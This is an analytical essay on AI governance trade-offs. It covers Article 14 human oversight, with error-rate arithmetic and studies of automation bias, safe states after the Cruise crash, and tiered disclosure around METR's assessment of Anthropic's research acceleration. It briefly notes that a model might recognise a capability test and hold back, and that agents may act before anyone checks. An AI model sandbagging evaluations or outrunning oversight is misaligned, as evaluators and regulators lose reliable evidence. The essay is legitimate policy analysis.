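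Choosing between A and B does require such a view. B finds ten more dangerous faults per hundred, while forty more tenants per hundred understand A. A city that balances the two should choose B only if it values finding one more fault above having four more tenants understand. Many people would, since a missed gas leak can kill. But tenants who understand their ranking can also report mistakes, so A's explanations may help the city find some of the faults that its software missed. The city could test that before deciding.

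A strict ranking of principles with safety first selects B, and would even if B found only one more fault than A. A fixed limit can select either A or B. If at least 60 tenants in 100 must understand the ranking, only A and C qualify, and A is the better of the two. If the software must find at least 90 faults in 100, only B qualifies. If both limits apply, no design passes, and under the EU Guidelines the city should not go ahead with the system in that form. If a framework leaves the choice to the city, the result may depend on who in the city makes it. The housing department, which has to answer for injuries, might prefer B, while a tenants' association might prefer A.

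### When "trade-off" is an excuse

Calling something a trade-off can make an avoidable failure look like a considered choice. Suppose the city already uses C and has only ever compared it with B. C misses more dangerous faults than B, but more tenants understand it. The vendor could then claim that a clear explanation requires missing those extra faults, and the city's figures would seem to confirm it. Only by considering design A would the city see that it could miss fewer faults without making the explanation less clear. Documentation alone would not expose the problem, because the city could write a careful and honest comparison of B and C. A company may similarly present secrecy about its AI system as necessary for security, but Sanderson and colleagues note that security experts have long questioned whether hiding a system's design protects it.

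This is a good reason to distrust many claims about trade-offs, but rejecting the idea of trade-offs altogether would not help the city choose between A and B. Whittlestone and colleagues warn that regulators who ignore conflicts may set unrealistically high standards, or protect one value while accidentally damaging another. They also argue that noting a tension does not mean accepting it, since it can show researchers where a better solution is needed. If a developer found a way to explain B's rankings as clearly as A's without losing accuracy, the conflict in the example would disappear.

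A more practical safeguard is that, before an organisation weighs one principle against another, it should have to show that it looked for a design that does better on one without doing worse on the other. UNESCO's rule against exceeding what is necessary comes closest to requiring this. It is difficult to decide how hard an organisation has to look. A small city may never hear of design A, and a vendor has little reason to mention a competitor's product that would make its own look worse.

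## When human oversight makes decisions less accurate or less safe

The frameworks ask for human oversight because people sometimes notice mistakes that a machine misses. A radiologist who sees that software has misread a scan can spare the patient an operation. But oversight can also make decisions less accurate or less safe. The same radiologist may overrule the software when it is right, and a worker who stops a machine at the wrong moment can cause the accident they wanted to prevent.

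### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, as consolidated in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Accuracy is not among these aims because another article covers it. A reviewer who prevents one wrongful arrest but causes three trivial delays could therefore serve Article 14's purpose while making the results less accurate overall.

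Besides helping overseers to understand the system and interpret its output, the provider must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- monitor the system for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output

- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

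The provider of a high-risk AI system can build human oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. According to *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German electrical engineering association VDE, deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and must suspend the system if a risk or malfunction arises.

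Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets its strictest rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match can do serious harm in those settings.

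The article warns against automation bias but not against *algorithm aversion*, the opposite habit of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. It also aims only for awareness, and an overseer who knows that people trust computers too much can still approve whatever is on the screen at the end of a long shift.

### What the standards add

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification, deals with controllability. Under ISO/IEC's definition, the controller can be a person or another program. The specification's main contribution is to treat taking control as a process that needs time and effort. It covers whether the controller can observe the system's state, how control passes from one party to another, what the transfer requires and how to handle uncertainty during it. Someone who takes over a moving vehicle needs a few seconds to understand the surrounding traffic, and there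 might be no one fully in control during that time.

A second ISO/IEC document, numbered 42105, will extend TS 8200 and give the committee a term for human oversight, which it has lacked. The catalogue entry for the document, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), describes its subject as "human control and monitoring of AI systems". The guidance is for all types of organisation and covers every stage of a system's life. The national bodies began a twelve-week ballot on the draft on 24 November 2025, and the German enquiry closed on 16 February 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed 42105 as under development in July.

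The European draft, prEN 18229-3, matters more for companies because it could become a harmonised standard and give a presumption of conformity with Article 14. The German standards body, DIN, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, so the text may still change. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. The provider has to link these to its risk management. One clause covers the "reaction timeframe", and another covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically impossible. An example would be software that blocks card payments within milliseconds, too fast for a bank employee to approve each decision.

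The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. A provider could meet a duty of awareness by adding a page to the manual, but a test can show that the manual didn't work. Separate clauses cover overload, limits on the residual risk where oversight is left to the deployer, the functions an overseer needs to disregard, override or reverse an output, and the transition to a safe state.

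Human oversight originally shared a part of EN 18229 with other topics. In February 2026, VDE still described a single planned standard, EN 18229-1, for logging, transparency and human oversight. In March, the Serbian standards institute (ISS) listed Part 3 as "Transparency and human oversight" in its catalogue entry for *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). By the end of May, DIN had registered Part 3 as a project on human oversight alone, and transparency later appeared as Part 2 in the Luxembourg list.

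Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) now covers only logging, and JTC 21 does not explain the split in the foreword. The dates suggest a practical reason. Part 1 was ready for comment in May and Part 3 about three months later, so the committee could move ahead on logging while it was still working on oversight. The disadvantage is that the parts depend on each other, because an overseer needs both good records and clear information about the system.

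### When review reduces errors

Whether a reviewer makes a system more accurate depends on how often the system is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer catches and how many correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overturns. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer overturns by mistake. After review, the remaining errors are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced:

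error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Without review the error rate is *e*, so review helps only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose software decides 1,000 housing applications and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects half of those errors, leaving 25, but also wrongly overturns 4% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 38 new errors. The housing office ends up with 63 wrong decisions, 13 more than it would have had without the review.

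Human oversight can reduce accuracy because correct outputs greatly outnumber errors, so even a small rate of wrong overrides produces many mistakes. The problem gets worse as the system improves. The table shows how many errors a reviewer with the same 4% rate of wrong overrides must catch to break even.

| System's error rate | Errors per 1,000 cases | Correct outputs wrongly overturned | Share of errors the reviewer must catch |
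|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 32 | 16% |
| 10% | 100 | 36 | 36% |
| 5% | 50 | 38 | 76% |
| 2% | 20 | 39 | Impossible |

If the software's error rate were below about 3.8%, this reviewer would do harm even if they caught every error. An organisation that upgrades its software but keeps the same review procedure may therefore turn a useful check into a harmful one without noticing.

A more suspicious reviewer can leave more errors than a less suspicious one. In the housing example, a reviewer who catches 70% of the software's errors but wrongly overturns 8% of its correct decisions leaves 91 errors. One who intervenes only in glaring cases might catch 30% of the errors and wrongly overturn 1% of the correct decisions, which leaves about 45. A reviewer with complete automation bias, who approves everything, leaves the original 50, so the review wastes money but doesn't make the decisions less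 accurate.

It also helps to choose which cases to review. Suppose a warning function picks out 100 of the 1,000 applications, and these contain 30 of the 50 errors. The original reviewer, with the same abilities, catches 15 errors and wrongly overturns about 3 correct decisions, so the total number of errors falls to 38. This supports the alert-triggered measures in the European draft, as long as the warnings are reliable enough to concentrate the errors in a small group.

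The formula gives every mistake equal weight. If wrongly refusing housing does much more damage than wrongly granting it, the office may prefer 63 mostly harmless mistakes to 50 worse ones. In the original example, reviewers correct 25 software errors and introduce 38 of their own, so review is worthwhile if the average error they correct does at least 1.52 times (38/25) as much harm as the average error they introduce. The formula also assumes that a reviewer who spots an error knows the right answer. That is always true when there are only two possible answers, but a doctor can recognise a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one.

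### Experiments with people who oversee AI

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Where the AI was more accurate than the person, the two together tended to do worse than the AI alone. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they mostly tested systems much weaker than today's.

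Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in a medical trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored higher than either group, so the doctors had good advice available but made little use of it.

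The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) studied whether oversight prevents discrimination, a question closer to the purpose of Article 14. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants". The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers trained two kinds of model on the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left both out, which reduced accuracy from about 91% to 85%.

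In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had advice from a fair model and a third had advice from a generic one. Those with advice saw how the model graded each characteristic. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose performed well. The researchers also told participants with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

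The warning did not help much. Participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, but the generic model led participants to discriminate against women and Italians. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

However, even when a model rated one applicant much higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model's advice, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion. With human oversight, decisions retained some of the model's discrimination but lost much of its accuracy.

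In later interviews and workshops, thirteen of the participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The experiment was simpler than real hiring, because nobody met an applicant and the applicants' characteristics fitted on one screen. But it tested experienced professionals with money at stake, whom employers might well appoint as overseers.

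In other experiments, people follow AI much more closely. *BiasLab* (2026) cites one in which people chose the candidates favoured by a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time, though they chose equally across groups without it. How much people rely on AI seems to vary a lot with the setting, so a rule that assumes people will either trust AI blindly or stubbornly distrust it will often be wrong.

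Bad AI advice can make doctors less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The AI's suggestions were correct for the first 10, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated and made far more errors than a hospital would accept, so these figures are a poor guide to how often radiologists make such mistakes at work. They do suggest that even expert reviewers may often miss errors that an AI presents confidently.

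Training doesn't reliably stop people from following wrong AI advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT suggestions containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who got error-free suggestions. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, visual or written explanations of an AI's output do not consistently reduce automation bias either, and occasionally increase trust in wrong advice. If so, more transparency can sometimes make human oversight worse.

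AI assistance can also make human review more accurate. A default judgment is a court's ruling against someone who did not respond to a claim, and courts have to check that the claimant has met the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared reviewers with and without an AI assistant. The assistant raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points across 204 paired comparisons and saved time. It also increased correct rejections, which made up most of the gain for one type of major error. The AI was helping people check documents, which is different from people overseeing an AI's decisions. Because the comparison was with unaided reviewers, it doesn't show whether the AI would have done even better alone.

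The choice of measure can decide whether oversight appears to work. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), which argues that oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable, three experts assessed 280 research runs without knowing how the AI had been set up. A run failed if the approved research contained a critical defect. If the human supervisor found a design flaw and refused to approve the work, the run counted as a failure successfully contained. This measure makes sense for preventing bad papers, but a supervisor who saw flaws in every run and approved none would never fail. An organisation that wants to know whether oversight helps must also count the good work that its reviewers reject.

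### Oversight as an excuse and the overseer as a scapegoat

Technology policy researcher Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like Article 14 can cause harm. He surveyed 41 policies and found that they relied on abilities that, according to the evidence, people mostly lack, such as recognising an algorithm's errors. The policies therefore gave little protection. They could also legitimise flawed systems, because a government can answer objections to an algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision.

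Suppose a city wants to use software to predict which families will neglect their children, and residents object that the software is unreliable and unfair to poor families. If the council promises that a social worker will review every prediction, the objection becomes much less persuasive, even if social workers rarely disagree with the software. Without that promise, the council might have had to fix or abandon the software.

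Green proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and show evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way. The public or its representatives would then have to approve. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency, since most of the policies he studied only require it to put a person in place. He did not conclude that agencies should let the algorithm decide alone.

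In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operators of automated systems to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. An operator can take the blame for an accident they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

The aftermath of a crash in Tempe, Arizona, partly fits her description. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The driver had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but also criticised Uber for its poor safety procedures and for doing too little to prevent the complacency that sets in when people watch a machine for hours. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they did charge the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

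Human oversight can conflict with accountability. Suppose a bank gives an employee 400 automated loan refusals to check in an eight-hour day, or 72 seconds each. The log records who approved each refusal, which satisfies the older ISO/IEC definition of accountability as tracing. If a refusal turns out to be discriminatory, the log identifies the employee, who had neither the time nor the information to notice. The OECD ties accountability to role and context, which gives a much better reason to hold the bank responsible. But adding a reviewer can still make the bank's responsibility harder to establish, because the bank can say that a trained person made the decision.

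### The case for better-designed oversight

Other researchers accept most of this evidence and conclude that organisations should design oversight better. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree that bad oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". They define oversight as effective only if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By this definition, the reviewer of housing applications who raises the number of errors from 50 to 63 is probably not overseeing the system effectively, however conscientious they are.

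*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four things an overseer must have: enough power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the right intentions for the role. The loan reviewer with 72 seconds per case doesn't have enough knowledge, and an employee who sees the problem but needs a manager's permission to override doesn't have enough power. The participants in the JRC experiment had the power to override, but some used it according to their own preferences for certain applicants, so giving them more authority would not have solved the problem.

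Gaube and colleagues also propose several layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist can correct individual reports, while a developer watches for a gradual loss of accuracy over many patients and a compliance officer can order retraining. This could especially help with discrimination, because someone who compares a thousand hiring decisions might notice a bias that a recruiter could not detect from one woman's rejection. The JRC's summary, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), similarly recommends moving from individual overseers to an integrated system that monitors both the AI and the people who use it.

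The most direct answer to Green is to test oversight before relying on it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that ordinary methods, such as checklists, cannot easily show whether oversight is effective. They can show that a stop button exists, but not whether anyone will press it in time. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's bad advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. They also mention successes, such as British child welfare workers who corrected wrong recommendations. Because oversight works in some settings and fails in others, they want the law to require tests.

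In a fairly simple version of such a test, a provider could give overseers a set of cases with known answers, including some where the system is wrong, and record the share of errors they catch and the share of correct outputs they overturn. It would then put these two rates into the formula, along with the error rate it expects in real use. The error rate in the test also needs to be realistic, because people who know that the system is wrong in a third of the cases will be much more alert than people who see one error a week.

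The case for better design is convincing for systems that produce one output at a time for a person to check, though the evidence is thin in places. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who work on recruitment software in Denmark, note that few studies compare the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring. Oversight is harder to design for AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the usual models of oversight assume a classifier whose output a person receives. An agent may send an email, change a database and place an order before anyone checks.

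The European Commission's independent advisers on science and ethics recommend stronger testing and human oversight for AI deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse (Ethics Advice Mechanism, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, joint statement, November 2026). People often have the least time to intervene in these deployments. It may be more useful for a person to set limits in advance and approve the few irreversible steps than to watch everything the system does.

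### When stopping is dangerous

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath and dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

An engineering firm hired by Cruise's lawyers found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after such a collision, which is often sensible, so nobody chose the manoeuvre at the time. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would stay where they were after a similar crash.

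Stopping and staying put would have been much safer in this crash, but a car that stops on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine creates a new danger. San Francisco's fire department had complained before the crash about driverless cars that blocked its vehicles. A stop button therefore only helps if the machine or the person pressing it can tell whether it is safe to stop there.

Functional safety engineers have dealt with this problem for decades in factories, railways and chemical plants. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly, such as a sensor that stops a press when a hand comes too close. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, applies the field's methods to AI. It builds on IEC 61508, the field's basic international standard, which defines a *safe state* as the state of the equipment when safety has been achieved,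 a definition that does not mention stopping.

A press is usually safe once it stops, but stopping an aircraft in flight or a ventilator that keeps a patient breathing would be fatal. IEC 61508 recognises that some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment, and that a machine may have to pass through several intermediate states before it reaches the final safe state. A driverless car with a failing sensor might slow down, keep its lane until the end of a tunnel and only then stop.

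Engineers begin with the hazards. For each one, they work out which state would be safe, and how quickly and how reliably the equipment must reach it. If the equipment must reach that state within half a second and a person needs three seconds to act, a human with a stop button cannot be the main protection. The "reaction timeframe" in the draft European standard raises the same issue for human oversight.

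AI makes this harder because engineers often can't predict how a trained model will behave in every situation. One approach in TR 5469 is to let the AI control the machine within limits enforced by a simpler non-AI function. For example, a warehouse robot could choose its own route while a conventional scanner slows it down whenever a person comes near. The scanner can be much easier to check than the model. TR 5469 sets no requirements, and the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series on the same subject was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité.

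Article 14 adopts an engineering phrase when it requires the stop procedure to bring a system to a halt "in a safe state". The phrase has a fairly clear meaning for a robot, but it is less clear for software that pays housing benefit, where stopping the system could leave thousands of tenants without rent money. A sensible safe state might be to continue the previous month's payments and hold back all new refusals until someone has checked them. Losing a benefit is not harm in ISO/IEC's sense, so a provider could follow the safety vocabulary exactly and never consider those tenants. Article 14 also protects fundamental rights, which gives the provider a reason to consider the tenants before anyone stops the system.

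## Publishing evidence about dangerous capabilities without helping misuse

If a company claims that its new, highly capable AI model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, outsiders can check this only with evidence that the company holds. The transparency principle favours publishing that evidence, but some of it would help criminals and some would help competitors. ISO/IEC's definitions of transparency address the first problem by stating that disclosure can violate security.

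A common compromise is *tiered access*, in which the public gets a summary, independent auditors see more, and regulators see whatever the law entitles them to. How well this works depends on who decides what each group sees.

### What outsiders need to check a safety claim

Suppose a company reports that its model scored badly on a test of the skills needed to make a biological weapon. The model may lack those skills, but the testers may also have given it poor instructions, or it may have recognised the test and held back. To rule out the last two explanations, an outsider needs to see the tasks, the instructions, the model's answers and the score that would have worried the company. Some of these details could also help someone trying to make such a weapon.

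| Detail | What an outsider could check with it | How somebody else could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and the model's answers | Whether the test measures the dangerous skill | Follow the answers as instructions |
| Prompts that brought out the model's best performance | Whether the testers tried hard enough | Repeat them to misuse the model |
| Design of filters and monitoring | Whether they would catch misuse | Find requests that they miss |
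| Training methods, computing power and scores of unreleased models | How fast capabilities are growing, and why | Copy what works and catch up |

Training methods mostly help other AI developers, since a criminal without a data centre can do little with them.

Some useful evidence would help neither group. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also criticised the survey's small sample and coarse answer options. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. Publishing the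 anonymous survey answers would not have helped anyone make a weapon, and any careful reader could have used them to spot the miscount.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. In Cotra's view, outside scientists will have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but they should not also have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Published evidence lets them form their own view and notice when an evaluator is incompetent or too friendly. It also lets companies learn from each other's safety work, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult.

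This last argument also explains why companies hold back from publishing. If rivals learn about safety methods mainly from publications, they can learn about faster training methods the same way. Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. When METR investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, it described its methods but withheld its prompts and code.

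### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This capability is indirectly dangerous because if AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI, models could improve faster than anyone can test them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models free of charge, mostly to analyse data. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic could decline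 individual requests. METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to those models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

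Part of the evidence was an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

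Readers can check how much this part of the argument depends on METR's choices. With a value of 1.1, for example, there would be hardly any acceleration. But test scores cannot show why progress sped up. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Some of the evidence METR used to weigh these explanations is missing from the published version.

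Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but it said, as quoted by Brinsa, that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

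### Anthropic's reason for the redactions

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, gave the same reason in a letter to a British House of Commons committee on 4 December. In the letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), White called the information "highly commercially sensitive". White also accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

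This reason is partly commercial and partly about safety. A method that makes research faster is worth a lot of money to Anthropic as long as competitors don't have it. But anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly also has a reason not to spread such a method, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for companies to "pace the frontier". Either motive alone could have led a company to redact the same sentences.

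A weakness of the safety argument is that the redacted evidence also bears on how fast Anthropic is accelerating. Governments would need to know this before deciding whether to slow any developer down. Secrecy may hold back competitors, but it also makes it harder for the public to judge whether Anthropic should be going so fast.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the assessment at all. This is reasonable while access is voluntary, because if Anthropic had expected METR to publish everything, it might have shown METR much less, and the public would have learned less too. Once the law requires a company to give access, the argument no longer applies, because the company can't withdraw it.

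### The August risk report

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had released the risk report in August, and METR had also seen a private version. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

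The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

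The public wording was literally consistent with an estimate of 1.97, but it left out the company's doubt about which side of the threshold it was on. Security concerns hardly explain the omission, because a competitor who learns that Anthropic's estimate is "roughly two, possibly more" still doesn't know how Anthropic did it. Anthropic could have disclosed this doubt with little security risk, but the public learned of it only because an auditor had seen both versions.

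On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

### How rules divide disclosure

In METR's case, a private agreement settled who saw what. Three public frameworks now contain rules on the same question.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps developers of large models comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. A company that signs it gives the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of its safety framework and a report on each model. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and describe its tests and safeguards. The public gets only summaries, and only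 where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. The company may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The Code's transparency chapter adds a further tier for firms that build products on someone else's model. These firms receive the technical information they need for their own work, but only the authorities are told how much computing power was used in training. The EU has therefore already decided that regulators, but not competitors, may see some of the information that Anthropic considers confidential.

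California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks. They may redact these documents only where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must also describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

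California law lists both trade secrets and public safety as grounds for redaction, without ranking them. A developer can therefore lawfully redact information for purely commercial reasons, but it should normally state that those are its reasons. The rule covers documents that developers themselves must publish, so it does not apply to METR's assessment.

The reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct is the loosest of the three. The G7 governments agreed the code in 2023 for organisations that develop advanced AI, and the OECD has run the reporting framework since February 2025. Companies volunteer to answer a questionnaire about matters such as how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers without verifying them. The questionnaire has no confidential part, so a company that doesn't want the public to know something will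 leave it out.

| Framework | What the public sees | What an authority sees | Grounds for withholding | Duty to mark what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | Unredacted safety framework and model reports | Effectiveness of safeguards; sensitive commercial information | No |
| SB 53 | Safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Also incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Yes, as far as the grounds allow |
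| Hiroshima reporting framework | The company's answers | Nothing more | None listed; the company decides | No |

The rules also differ on unreleased models that companies use internally, which were central to METR's findings. Mowshowitz notes that the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when recent internal models were included. Under the EU Code, the model report is due when a company puts the model on the market, so a model used only internally may never have one. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, by default every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders have to trust that the office reads them critically.

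### Secrecy about the government's own tests

The United States government also tests models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that the arrangement amounts to licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

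The administration has kept the framework largely secret. In early November it was refusing to release information, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

A government can have good reasons to keep test questions secret, because developers could train their models to pass a published test and some questions about weapons are dangerous in themselves. But it could publish which kinds of risk it tests for, who makes the decision, how a company can object and how many models have failed, without revealing the questions. If it doesn't, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests are strict or whether the government treats a company it dislikes more harshly than its competitors.

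Under tiered access, the public can accept summaries only if it trusts somebody who sees the rest of the evidence. METR told its readers that important evidence was missing and roughly what kind. If a regulator won't describe its tests, its approval of a model gives people little reason to believe that the model is safe.

### What tiered access solves

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for an intermediate tier. The company wants to be publicly accountable but says it can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and "reasoned conclusions".

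Letting an auditor see unpublished material removes much of the conflict between transparency and security. The auditor can check that the testers used a good prompt without anyone publishing a dangerous one. The auditor can also compare a company's public statements with its internal ones, as METR did with the August report. A company that knows this will happen has a reason to write more carefully.

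A secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. If each person who knows it has an independent 1% chance of leaking it within a year, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 3% for three people, 18% for twenty and 63% for a hundred. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why a company might give three auditors information that it would not send to a whole government department.

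Outside attackers also target auditors. In March 2026 attackers stole an access key for public models from METR (2026), and in May others tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its systems it had mistakenly exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. To limit the damage from leaks, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

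### What tiered access leaves to trust

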